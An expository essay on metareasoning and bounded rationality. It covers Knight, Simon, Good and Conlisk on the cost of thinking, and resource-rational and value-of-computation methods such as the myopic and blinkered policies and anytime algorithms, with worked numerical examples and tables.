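# How much to think before acting, and the regress of deciding how to decide

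## Acting, thinking and thinking about thinking: the levels and their costs

Metareasoning is reasoning that selects, monitors or stops other reasoning. A person does it when she decides to spend another evening thinking about a choice, and a chess program does it when it allots two minutes to a move. Economists, philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists all study it because thinking uses time and energy that the thinker could spend on something else.

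*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, a philosophical paper, uses the example of deciding how much to save for retirement this year. Someone with a free hour for this decision could spend it in four ways, and time spent on one is not available for the others. She could act, by logging in to her pension account and raising the monthly contribution. She could deliberate about the action, by working out what she would have at sixty-five under several contributions. She could improve her way of deliberating, say by learning how compound interest works or by building a spreadsheet that she can reuse every year. Or she could check whether her way of deliberating works, by comparing the projections she made five years ago with what the account now holds.

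The object level is the problem she is trying to solve or the action she must choose, here a number of dollars. The meta-level consists of decisions about how to think about that problem, including whether to think about it at all. Working through the projections is object-level reasoning. Deciding to work through them instead of copying last year's figure is a meta-level decision, and so is deciding whether to spend the hour on the spreadsheet or the old projections. The two levels are easy to confuse because a half-hour with a calculator is both reasoning about savings and the result of a decision to reason.

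*Two paradoxes* builds the levels one at a time. In the problem D0, the options are amounts of money. D1 adds procedures for choosing an amount, and D2 adds ways of choosing among those procedures. There is no obvious reason for the construction to stop at D2.

The same paper separates two jobs that people do at the meta-level, monitoring their reasoning and controlling it. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Monitoring means noticing that the quick answer might be wrong, and control means deciding whether to accept it or do the sum. Control can fail by letting an unreliable shortcut run or by interrupting a reliable one for a needless calculation. To avoid ever accepting a bad shortcut, a person would have to override every shortcut, which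 would be far too slow. So someone who monitors and controls her reasoning well will still get some easy questions wrong, and a single silly mistake is poor evidence that she thinks too little.

This kind of monitoring happens within one problem. Comparing five years of projections with the outcomes is a larger job because it tests a method over many uses.

Deliberation cost is whatever the agent gives up by thinking: time, energy, money, or a chance that passes while she decides. In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, the economist John Conlisk (1996) distinguished the cost of thinking about one particular decision from the general cost of all-purpose mental training, which a person draws on in many decisions over many years. Part of what people pay for schooling goes to this general training, as an investment in "learning to think". The distinction fits the Sunday hour fairly well, since she could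 spend it on projections for this year's choice or on learning about compound interest, which would help with every later one. Checking fits less neatly, because it gives her a better idea of how far to trust the method she already has but need not produce a decision or a skill.

### Why standard decision theory leaves thinking out

In the standard theory, an agent assigns a probability and a utility (a number for how good it is) to each possible consequence of each action, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. If an action's possible consequences x₁, x₂ and so on have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility is the sum of pᵢ·u(xᵢ). The theory assumes that this calculation takes no time and uses no resources. In *Resource Rationality*, the philosopher Thomas Icard (2023) describes the theory as idealising away the agent's internal costs.

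The theory also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows everything that follows from what she knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reports an example that Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, raised as a problem for the theory in 1967. A person is asked to bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she must compute that digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would "entail paradox". He was inclined to believe it would, but could not demonstrate it.

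Such an agent has already drawn every conclusion that an hour of reflection could bring her, so she has no use for the Sunday hour or a better spreadsheet. Only agents who have not yet worked out what their own knowledge implies need to decide how much to think.

Economists routinely include the cost of information in a decision. For example, a firm can compare the price of a larger market survey with what the survey is likely to be worth. Conlisk finds it curious that his profession embraced costly information but avoided costly deliberation, since both are inputs to the same decision and an economist could model them in similar ways. But Savage's bettor lacks a calculation rather than an observation, since the digit follows from the definition of π. Adding the cost of that calculation to the problem isn't enough, because the enlarged problem also takes thought to solve, and that further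 thought has a cost too.

### Knight, Simon and Good

The idea that the effort of thinking can outweigh its benefits is older than Savage's difficulty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight discusses Alfred Marshall's example of a boy who picks and eats berries until the next handful no longer seems worth the effort. Knight remarks in a footnote that the boy does not deliberate very far, and that this is no criticism of him, because "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberating and estimating are more trouble than they are worth. In a neighbouring footnote, he says that people eat bread until they want no more of it, because stopping at exactly the best point would take more calculation than the last slice is worth.

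Later writers quote the remark about the boy as a founding statement of bounded rationality, but Knight used it more conservatively. He went on to claim that such lapses tend to offset one another, so that a market behaves as if everyone in it calculated with the utmost precision. On that view, an economist can admit that people economise on thought and still keep the old theory. This defence works only if the errors are random, but Conlisk, surveying the experimental psychology of the following decades, reports that they are typically systematic, which means that many people err in the same direction. *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, a study of Knight's views on psychology, reports that he discussed several biases and two systems of reasoning, a quick and error-prone one and a slower one that follows rules.

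Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, wanted to replace the all-calculating agent of economics with one whose choices are compatible with the information and computing power that real organisms have. He argued that some of the constraints on a decision lie inside the organism that makes it, and that a theorist should treat a limited memory, like a limited budget, as part of the problem.

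Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a preset standard and then taking it. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* gives the example of someone booking a hotel room for a conference. She wants a room under $150, within five miles of the venue, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets every requirement. This is quick, but it has some odd effects. A room at $149 and a room at $1 count the same. A rewards programme makes no difference because it was not on her list, and no saving on the price can make up for a missing breakfast. She may pass over an excellent room at $100 because it is six miles away, then book a barely adequate one at the top of her price range.

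Knight's phrase would make this choice both rational and irrational, which the paper objects sounds uncomfortably paradoxical. Much of the discomfort goes away once we specify which level we are judging. The room was a poor choice at the object level, but satisficing may still have been a good way to use ten minutes.

Simon's 1976 essay *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality* contrasts substantive rationality, which concerns whether an action suits the agent's goals, with procedural rationality, which concerns how the agent chose it. Simon wrote that "Behavior is procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation." He argued that economists had no need of psychology once they assumed that people were substantively rational and pursued utility or profit. How people reach a decision makes no difference to the economist if they reliably choose the best action, but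 if they don't, the procedure matters a good deal, as do the time and effort it takes.

The statistician I. J. Good instead kept maximisation as the standard. He used "type I rationality" for maximising expected utility as if thought were free, and "type II rationality" for maximising it after allowing for the cost of thinking. An agent who is rational in the type II sense can decline to compute Savage's digit, treat the ten possibilities as equally likely, and bet accordingly. Good also worked on the standard theory. His *Rational Decisions*, a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 that was reprinted in a 1992 collection, included a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates.

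Simon and Good agree that thinking takes time and effort. Simon treats this as a reason to stop looking for the best option, whereas Good thinks the agent should take the time and effort into account and still do as well as she can. From Good's point of view, satisficing looks like an inferior form of maximising. Icard repeats a joke to that effect by the economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt, who described satisficing as maximisation "with only constraints and no maximization".

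### Performance less cost

Icard points out that "bounded rationality" now refers to two projects that are easy to confuse. Some researchers treat rationality as a matter of degree, keep the standard theory as the ideal, and document how people fall short of it. Much of the work on biases is of this kind. Others treat bounded rationality as a separate standard for agents with limited time, information and computing power, one that a person can fully meet. The hotel guest who misses the $100 room has failed by the standard theory, but whether she has failed by the standard for limited agents depends on how much time and effort a more careful search would have taken.

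Icard gives the separate standard a simple form. Let π stand for a program, which is any procedure that takes in information, processes it in some way and ends in an action. (The letter has nothing to do with the number in Savage's bet.) Then

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

where U(π) measures how well the program performs in a given environment, usually on average, and C(π) is the cost of running it. A program is resource rational to the extent that V(π) is high among the programs that the agent could feasibly run.

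Some invented numbers illustrate the formula. Suppose that copying last year's contribution is worth $1,000 to the saver, in expectation, and takes no thought. An hour with a calculator would raise the worth of her decision to $1,300, and two weekends with an adviser would raise it to $1,350. If she values the hour at $50 and the weekends at $900, the three programs score $1,000, $1,250 and $450, so she should spend the hour with the calculator. If she is so pressed that she values the hour at $400, the calculator scores only $900 and she should copy last year's figure. Consulting the adviser scores lowest in both cases, even though it produces the best decision.

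Conlisk had earlier written down a version in which the amount of thinking is continuous. The decision maker has a rule of thumb that she can use without thinking. Each unit of thought T costs c and moves her decision, with some random error, from the rule of thumb towards the perfect decision. She should choose T to maximise the expected payoff of her decision minus cT. If c is prohibitively high, she follows the rule without thinking, and if c is zero, she thinks without limit and reaches the perfect decision, as standard theory assumes. For values of c in between, her decision depends partly on the rule, partly on thought and partly on the random error.

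The formula gives an outsider's assessment, and the agent doesn't need to calculate V(π) herself. In some situations the best program includes no deliberation, and an agent who stopped to work this out would already have done worse than if she had simply acted.

The other is where the costs come from. Icard understands them as opportunity costs, so the cost of using a resource is the value of what the agent would otherwise have done with it. Theorists need a separate cost term because they cannot list every possible use of the saver's Sunday and compare the uses directly. Nearly everything takes time and the chemical fuel of brain cells, so the list would be too long to write. Theorists therefore count something measurable, such as minutes or steps of computation, and convert it into units of value at a fixed rate, which they often estimate from the very behaviour they want to explain. Applying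 one rate to all programs limits how freely they can invent costs to make any behaviour look sensible. But whether behaviour counts as rational still depends on how somebody describes the task and its costs, and Icard concedes that theorists often know too little about either for the equation to be well defined.

If U covers only a single decision, the formula makes improving and checking look wasteful. The hour spent on compound interest does little for this year's contribution, and the comparison with old projections may do nothing for it. Their benefits come later, so U has to cover a series of future decisions, many of which the saver cannot yet foresee. This makes it harder than the equation suggests to decide how to divide limited time between acting, deliberating, improving methods and checking them. Each such division is also a decision that she could spend time thinking about first,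 and it is not obvious that the levels ever end.

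## The value of one more step of thinking

Icard's formula evaluates a whole way of thinking from the outside. Someone halfway through a problem has a narrower decision to make, whether to take another step of thinking or act on what she has. If she ignores the higher levels, this looks like an ordinary choice. She can weigh the time and effort the step would take against how much it may improve what she does afterwards.

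The tools for doing so came from the study of information. In 1966 Ronald Howard worked out how much a decision maker should pay for a piece of information. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, credit J. E. Matheson with applying the idea to calculation in 1968, and add that Good independently proposed using it to guide a chess program's search. Eric Horvitz took up the idea at Stanford in the 1980s, as did Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald at Berkeley, whose *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) became a standard reference. Their approach, called rational metareasoning, treats a computation as an action whose only benefit is a better choice later, since it changes nothing outside the agent.

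### What a calculation is worth

Suppose that action A yields 50 for certain, while B yields either 0 or 90 with equal chance. B is worth 45 on average, so an agent who has to act at once takes A. Now suppose she can first do a calculation that would reveal what B yields. Half the time she learns that B yields 90 and switches to it, and otherwise she stays with A. She now averages 70 instead of 50, so she should do the calculation if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 20 to her, and just take A if they are worth more.

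The calculation helps her because she chooses after seeing the result, and it helps only when the result changes her choice. It doesn't improve B, and her estimate of B is equally likely to move to 0 or 90, so the average is still 45. If A were worth 95, she would choose A either way, and the calculation would have no value however much she learned about B.

The value of computation is the expected improvement in the final decision, less the cost of the thinking. If the agent will act straight after the calculation, it is

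value of computation = E[M′] − M − c

where M is the expected payoff of the option that looks best now, E[M′] is the average, over the possible results, of what the best-looking option will be worth afterwards, and c is the cost. In the example this comes to 70 − 50 − c. When more thinking might follow, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use a fuller definition that they take from Russell and Wefald. It counts the improvement from doing the computation and then continuing in the best possible way, less the cost of all the computations involved. The rule for the agent follows directly: take the computation with the highest value, and when none has a positive value, act.

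Savage's difficulty with the digit of π also arises here, because the answer to a calculation may follow from what the agent already knows. These researchers deal with it by letting her assign probabilities to the results of her own calculations, as she would to the results of an experiment she has not yet run. In *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) therefore defined the expected value of computation in terms of the beliefs the agent might hold afterwards and how likely she is to reach each one.

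An earlier paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987), separates what an answer contributes to a decision from what the user loses by waiting for it. In its example, a computer monitoring a patient in intensive care must decide whether to start a costly treatment. The decision depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition, which the computer can estimate more precisely by running more random simulations. A physician has specified in advance how quickly an answer loses value with delay. Multiplying the value of the estimate by this discount gives a curve that rises to a peak and then falls. The computer should stop at the peak, even though more simulations would improve the estimate. If the patient suddenly runs short of oxygen, answers lose value faster, and a method that gives a rougher answer sooner becomes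 the better choice. Horvitz drew these curves to illustrate the trade-off and did not measure them.

### Valuing each step as if it were the last

To use the fuller definition, an agent has to know how she would continue after the next step, which means valuing the later steps too. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, avoid this with the myopic rule, which values each step as if it were the last before acting.

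They tried the method on the board game Othello. A game program looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies, and the meta-level decision is which branch to examine next and when to stop examining and move. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) refined the method so that the program could estimate the value of examining a single further reply. The program first discards positions where no change in the estimate could alter which move looks best. It then repeatedly takes the step whose expected benefit most outweighs the time it uses. When no remaining step is worth the time, it plays the move that looks best.

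Russell's program played against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks ahead to a fixed depth and skips only the branches that provably cannot affect the result. Both programs judged positions by the same formula. Against a search to depth two, Russell's program won eight games and lost eight, examining about 9,300 positions to its opponent's 44,900. Against a search to depth six, it won six games to two, with about 76,000 positions to 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show which program is stronger, but even a draw would have been striking with a sixtieth of the positions. These counts do not include the time the program spent valuing the positions.

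### Where the myopic rule fails

Russell and Wefald themselves showed that the assumption behind the rule does not hold in general. For example, suppose option A is worth 62 for certain and option B has two parts, each worth 0 or 40 with equal chance. Revealing a part costs 1. B is worth 40 on average, so A looks better. If the agent reveals one part and finds 40, B's average value rises to 60, still less than 62. If she finds 0, it falls to 20. One look never changes her choice, so its value under the myopic rule is −1, and she takes A without looking.

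But she could look at the first part and go on to the second only if the first is good. Half the time the first part is 0, and she stops and takes A for 62. Otherwise she takes the second look, which shows that B is worth either 80 or 40, so she ends up with 80 or 62, an average of 71. Her overall average is 66.5 before costs. She takes one and a half looks on average, which leaves her with 65 after costs, 3 more than if she took A straight away. Committing to both looks in advance would gain only 2.5, because she would sometimes look at the second part when it couldn't change her choice.

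Callaway and colleagues note that the myopic rule is optimal when each further computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Here the returns increase. The first look alone does not improve the decision, but the second is worth 9, before its cost, if the first part is good.

Their example is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives and can run slow simulations of what it will do to each city. In their model, evacuating a city costs 1, failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits badly costs 20, and the chance of such damage starts at 10 per cent. Not evacuating therefore has an expected cost of 2, so without further information she evacuates. One reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 5 per cent, which makes the expected cost of not evacuating 1, the same as evacuating. A second lowers it to about 3.3 per cent, which makes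 it better to leave people at home. A manager who values simulations one at a time would see no reason to run the first, because no single result could make leaving people at home better than evacuating.

### Deliberation as a decision process

Hay and colleagues modeled deliberation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice, to define precisely the best way of thinking. Such a process consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. In the meta-level version, a state is the set of results the agent has obtained so far, which determines her beliefs. In each state, she can either run one of the computations still available or stop. A computation takes her to a new state, with probabilities that follow from her current beliefs, and brings a reward of −c. When she stops, she receives the expected payoff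 of the option that then looks best.

A policy specifies what to do in every state. Its value is

V = E[M_N − cN]

where N is the number of computations that she performs and M_N is the expected payoff of her best option when she stops. This is performance less cost again, except that the agent now pays the cost one step at a time and can decide at each step whether to go on.

The example with the two-part option is small enough to solve by working backwards from the end:

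| What she has revealed | Estimate of B | Act now | Look once, then act | Best plan from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 62 | 61 | 65 (look) |
| First part is 40 | 60 | 62 | 70 | 70 (look) |
| First part is 0 | 20 | 62 | 61 | 62 (stop) |

The 65 in the first row is the average of 70 and 62, minus 1 for the first look. The myopic rule compares only "act now" with "look once, then act". It gives the right answer once she has seen the first part, but she never sees that part if she follows the rule from the start.

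Hay and colleagues proved that the optimal policy stops with probability one. Thinking can't gain the agent more than perfect information would, so the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the example, knowing both parts would be worth 4.5 and c is 1, so the bound is 4.5 looks on average, well above the 1.5 that the best plan uses.

There need not be any fixed limit, though. Suppose A succeeds half the time, B's success rate is equally likely to be one-third or two-thirds, and the agent can simulate B. Her beliefs depend only on the number of simulated successes minus the number of failures. If each simulation takes little enough effort, she should continue while this difference is −1, 0 or 1. When successes and failures happen to alternate, she keeps returning to 0, where she is as uncertain as when she began and has just as much reason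 to continue, since she cannot recover the effort already spent. On an unlucky run, she can spend more effort on deciding than the decision was worth without having made a mistake. The paper's introduction describes this as a policy that may "compute forever", although by the theorem just mentioned the probability of that is zero.

Another of their theorems shows that whenever the myopic rule selects a computation, the optimal policy also computes. If one step of computation followed by action beats acting now, that step followed by the best possible continuation must also beat acting now. So in any given state the myopic rule may stop too early but never too late. The theorem covers only whether to compute, and the rule can still select the wrong computation.

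As a partial converse, stopping is optimal if the myopic rule would stop now and in every state the agent could reach from here. The two-part example fails this condition because the rule would not stop after a good first part. Where the condition holds, it can give a firm limit on the number of simulations. Hay and colleagues considered a choice between an option with a known payoff and one with an unknown success rate, where payoffs run from 0 to 1 and every success rate is equally likely at the start. They showed that the optimal policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each simulation. If c is 0.001, the limit is 247.

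These results assume a constant cost per computation and an agent who knows how likely each outcome is. The model can easily accommodate a deadline by including the time in the state. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) extends the framework to settings the agent does not yet fully know, such as a choice between gambles with unknown odds.

### Looking further ahead along one option

Solving the process exactly is impractical for all but small problems, so most of the work has gone into approximations. One candidate is to score each option separately by how much thought it deserves. This approach works in many bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and keeps whatever they pay. J. C. Gittins proved in 1979 that in a large class of these problems, the gambler does best by scoring each machine separately and playing the one with the highest score.

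Hay and colleagues found a small example showing that an agent can't always decide which option to investigate first by scoring each option separately. One option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with the two values equally likely for each option. There is also a fallback of known value. Finding out the value of either uncertain option subtracts 0.2 from the result. If the fallback is worth 0, the agent should start with the first option, for an expected result of 1.05 rather than 1.01. If the fallback is worth 1, the agent should start with the second, for 1.20 rather than 1.14. The uncertain options are the same in both cases, so scores based on each option alone would also be the same and would favor the same option both times.

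Their own approximation, the blinkered policy, values a computation by allowing for any number of further computations, provided that they all concern the same option. Both looks in the two-part example concern B, so the blinkered policy solves it exactly. In general, its estimates lie between the myopic ones and the true ones. But the policy requires each computation to bear on only one option, which is seldom true in planning, where one fact can affect many plans at once.

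They tested the policy on choices among 25 options with unknown success rates, over a wide range of simulation costs and 1,000 trials. They measured regret, which is how far the chosen option fell short of the best one, plus the cost of the simulations. The blinkered policy clearly outperformed every rival. The myopic rule's results levelled off because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change the choice. UCB1, a widely used formula for bandit problems, selected simulations poorly even with a good stopping rule.

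UCB1 does poorly here because it solves a different problem. A gambler loses money on every bad pull, so she should avoid machines that look poor. A simulated pull takes the same amount of computation whichever option it tests, and an option that looks poor may be the one worth checking. In a second test, each method had a fixed budget of between 200 and 2,000 simulations, so none had to decide when to stop, and UCB1 again did considerably worse than rules based on the value of information.

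Hay and colleagues also modified Pachi, a strong program for the board game Go. Pachi chose which games to simulate with UCT, a method that applies UCB1 at every branch of the tree. For the first move in the tree only, they replaced UCT with an estimate of how likely further simulations were to change the choice. When this estimate was low, the modified program stopped early and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9×9 board, it won up to 64 per cent of its games against the original, with 10,000 simulated games per move. The advantage was smaller with far fewer or far more simulations per move. They chose the stopping threshold by trying several values against the same opponent, which probably overstates the advantage a little.

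Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, objects that the Go program treats each first move as having a fixed value, when a move's value depends partly on how well the player will think later. His example is a chess player short of time who passes over a complicated move because she doubts she can work it out. He therefore defines two values for an action, one assuming no further thinking and the other assuming unlimited thinking, though a real player's remaining time lies somewhere between the two. He measures a computation by how much it raises these values. In two test environments, one of them peg solitaire, search methods built on these values did about as well as the best alternative, or better.

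### Learning what a computation is worth

Callaway and colleagues took a cue from evidence that people learn by experience which mental steps pay off. Rather than calculating the value of a computation, their program learns to estimate it. The myopic value is usually too low, and the value of perfect information is an upper limit, so the truth should lie somewhere in between. They estimate the value as a weighted mix:

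estimate = w₁ × (myopic value before cost) + w₂ × (value of knowing everything) + w₃ × (value of knowing everything relevant to this computation) − w₄ × (cost of one step)

The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, because a first step often leads to others, and each carries its own penalty. The program tries different weights on practice problems and keeps the ones that earn the highest reward after penalties.

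The two-part example shows why such a mix can work, since four numbers are enough there to reproduce the best plan. If all the weight is on knowing everything and w₄ is 1.5, the first look scores 4.5 − 1.5 = 3, which is its true value. The second look scores 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 after a good first part, so the agent takes it, and −1.5 after a bad one, so she stops.

Their first test was a yes-or-no prediction with up to 29 pieces of evidence, each with a cost. The problem was small enough for them to calculate the true values and compare. When a step cost 0.001, the best-fitting mix relied mainly on the value of perfect information, with a weight of 0.76 against 0.46 for the myopic value, and multiplied the cost of a step by four and a half. (This was a statistical fit, so the weights did not have to add up to 1.) When a step cost 0.1, the best fit was the myopic rule, which values each step as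 if it were the last. That makes sense, since the assumption does no harm when at most one step is worth taking. Across all costs, the learned policy came within 5.2 per cent of the optimum. At every cost where the optimal policy took more than one step, the learned policy beat the myopic rule by between 7 and 36 per cent.

They then compared it with more rivals on two harder tasks. In one, the agent chose among two to five options with unknown success rates, much as in the experiments of Hay and colleagues. In the other, she planned a route through a branching tree with a hidden gain or loss of 1 at each point, which she could reveal at a price before setting off. The scores are average payoffs after the cost of thinking, and for the trees they are per step of the route:

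| Method | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mix | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| General-purpose deep learning | 0.58 | not tested |
| Always think as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The optimum for the first task was 0.660. For the trees, it could be calculated only at the two smallest sizes, because larger trees would have taken more than six hours each. At those sizes the learned policy reached 98.4 per cent of the optimum. The blinkered policy was slightly ahead on the first task, and its advantage came from cases where the penalty for thinking was very small. Its assumption about separate options doesn't hold for the trees, so it had to be modified for them, and the modified version fell behind. The myopic rule did much better than unlimited thinking on both tasks, so it is a reasonable place to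 start despite its faults. The deep-learning program did worse than the myopic rule, even with more than five times as many practice rounds as the learned policy.

All of these scores leave out the time it takes to decide which computation to do. Callaway and colleagues included it in the tornado problem, where the manager has 24 hours, one supercomputer, and 10 or 30 cities to consider, and each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Their program chose the next simulation in a few milliseconds. Even when they counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, the program lost at most one simulation over the whole day and made better evacuation decisions than a manager who spread the simulations evenly. However, spreading simulations evenly is a weak baseline, and they did not include the time spent training the program in advance. In further tests with unrealistically fast simulations,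 careful choice was often worthwhile even when it halved the number of simulations the manager could run. It stopped being worthwhile once a simulation took much less time than choosing it.

The method suits problems in which each step of thinking takes a lot of time or computation and the same kind of problem keeps coming up, so that the results of training can be used many times. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, see a natural example in software that searches for the best learning method for a dataset. Such a program can judge a candidate method only by running it, which is slow, and it has to divide both data and time between training candidates and testing them. Some existing tools already reason about when to stop exploring new candidates and re-examine the most promising ones, but Hüllermeier and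 his co-authors doubt that any of them does so in a provably optimal way.

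## Cases in which the best amount of thinking can be calculated

For a few kinds of problem, someone can work out in advance how long to think, or at least when to stop. Conlisk describes the general form of such problems using two tasks. Problem P is to find the action with the highest payoff. Problem F(P) is to choose how much effort to spend on P so as to maximize the expected payoff minus the cost of the effort. If thinking is worth starting and has diminishing returns, the agent should continue until one more unit of effort would add exactly as much to the expected payoff as it costs. In 1964 Baumol and Quandt called a decision that meets this condition "optimally imperfect" and wrote that one can "easily formulate" the condition. Conlisk disputes "easily", because they did not present such a model and few economists have done so since. He also asks why someone who can't solve P should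 be able to solve F(P), which is often more complicated and also takes effort to solve.

Conlisk's partial answer is that an agent who meets similar problems repeatedly might settle on the right amount of effort by trial and error, without calculating it. This requires that the best amount stay the same from one problem to the next, and that the agent converge on it. Conlisk thinks these conditions are delicate, and he allows that economists may have to assume that agents use the best amount of effort simply because the assumption is convenient.

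Computer scientists are in a better position, since they can run the same method on many problems and record how its answers improve.

### A known curve and a constant cost

A route planner can start with any round trip that visits every stop, then keep looking for shorter ones. It has a usable route whenever someone interrupts it. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the name "anytime algorithms" for such methods, and the term "performance profile" for the curve that shows how the expected quality of a method's answer depends on its running time.

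With a performance profile and a cost of time, F(P) becomes a short calculation. Suppose that after t hours of thinking the answer is worth

100(1 − e^(−t/τ))

so it starts at 0 and approaches 100. The constant τ measures how slowly it improves: after τ hours the answer is worth 63, and each further τ hours closes 63 per cent of the remaining gap. Let τ be 2 and let each hour cost 10. The answer improves at a rate of (100/τ)e^(−t/τ) per hour, and the agent should stop when this rate has fallen to 10. Solving for t gives

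t = τ ln(100/(10τ))

or about 3.2 hours. By then the answer is worth 80 and the thinking has cost 32.2, for a net 47.8.

An agent who is wrong about τ will choose a different time. The true value in each row below is still 2.

| Value of τ she believes | Hours she thinks | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 37.7 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 45.4 |
| 2 (correct) | 3.2 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 47.3 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 41.2 |
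| 10 or more | 0 | 0 |

Being wrong by a factor of two in either direction loses her very little, because the net result hardly changes near the optimum. A larger error can lose her the whole gain. If she believes that τ is 10, she expects no net gain from even the first hour, so she never starts.

The best number of hours rises and then falls as τ increases, because a fast problem needs little time and a very slow one isn't worth much time. No belief about τ would make her think for longer than 3.7 hours, so the serious mistakes in this example all come from thinking too little. They are also hard to correct, because an agent has to start work to notice that the answer is improving faster than she expected.

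### Deadlines

Delay may do no harm until a deadline, after which an answer is useless. An agent with a single problem should then use all the time she has. If the deadline in the example is two hours away and delay does no other harm, her answer will be worth 63.

A decision maker with several problems must also divide her thinking time among them. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, imagine a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. The company knows exactly how much it would save by spending any amount of computing time on each city. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third city. The extra hour changes how the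 company should use the other five, because the sixth hour on the third city adds at least 1.5 to the savings, but only if the first five were spent there too.

If all three curves flattened steadily, the company could find the best division by giving each successive minute to the city where it would save the most, because no curve would start slowly and steepen later. But Conitzer and Sandholm point out that real curves seldom flatten steadily. Many methods have a setup phase in which nothing improves. A route planner's answers can also start improving again when it runs out of useful swaps between two links and moves on to swaps among three.

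Suppose instead that the deadline is uncertain. The opportunity may vanish at any moment, at a rate of 10 per cent an hour however long it has already lasted, and the agent gets nothing if it vanishes before she acts. She should keep thinking only while the value of her answer is growing by more than 10 per cent an hour. With τ = 2, she should stop after 3.6 hours, when her answer is worth 83 and there is a 70 per cent chance that the opportunity remains, so she receives 58 on average. The opportunity lasts ten hours on average, but if she had known that it would last exactly ten hours, she could have thought until the end and received 99.

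This assumes that a late answer is worth nothing. If she must instead act at the deadline on whatever answer she has, and thinking has no other drawback, she loses nothing by thinking until then. This is why anytime methods are useful.

Sometimes the agent must also decide when to begin. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026), a position paper about language models that receive their input gradually, gives a made-up example. Four blocks of text arrive one second apart, the input ends after four seconds, and the answer is due half a second later. Counting what the question asks about takes a quarter of a second per block, but the system can't start until it knows the question. Building an index that could answer any question takes three quarters of a second per block.

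If the question comes only at the end, the count finishes too late, but the index is ready in time. The system could also guess the question early and run the count for the guessed question. With 3.5 seconds of processor time, the index is better than a guess that is right 60 per cent of the time. With 2.75 seconds, the full index can't be finished, so guessing becomes the best of the listed plans.

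### Watching the answer improve

All of these agents choose their thinking time before they start. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, call this fixed allocation. It works well when the agent knows how quickly the answer will improve. Otherwise she can do better by monitoring, which means checking the answer as she goes and deciding each time whether to continue.

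For example, suppose that for half of all problems of some type, the answer improves quickly, with τ = 1, and for the other half it never improves. Each hour still subtracts 10 from the payoff. An agent who fixes her time in advance should choose 1.6 hours, which nets her 23.9 on average. If she instead checks after six minutes whether the answer has improved, she can drop the problems where it hasn't, losing 1 on each, and work on the others for 2.3 hours in total. This nets her 33.0 on average. Checking is worthwhile as long as it subtracts less than about 9 from her payoff.

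Monitoring is also useful under a deadline, since a system that predicts it will be late can abandon the task and save its resources. Hansen and Cohen (1992), in *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, observed that the planner Phoenix predicted such failures using handmade rules that its designers had adjusted by trial and error. They found no principled method for constructing the best rules and set out to derive one.

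A monitor needs a more detailed performance profile that gives the chance of reaching each level of quality after a little more time, given the quality now. It can then apply the myopic rule, which is to stop as soon as the expected gain from the next step is less than the loss from the added delay. The rule is optimal when returns diminish and each unit of time causes the same loss, as in the τ example, though Hansen and Zilberstein add that checking must take negligible time. If the quality curve has a flat stretch in the middle, the rule can stop the work there, before quality starts rising again.

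For such curves, Hansen and Zilberstein work backwards from the longest time the program may run, when it has to stop. One step earlier, for each level of quality, they compare the value of stopping with the average value of continuing and record the better choice. They repeat this back to the beginning. The resulting table has an entry for every time and every level of quality, so the monitor only has to look up "stop" or "continue" while the program is running. If checking uses resources, the table also gives the time until the next check, so the program may check often, rarely or never, depending on how much it would gain from checking.

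The table is the best policy only if the solution's current quality contains everything useful for predicting further progress. The monitor must also be able to measure that quality, which is difficult in route planning. A route of length 250 is perfect if no shorter one exists, but poor if the shortest has length 100. The monitor can't determine the shortest length without solving the problem, so it has to estimate the route's quality.

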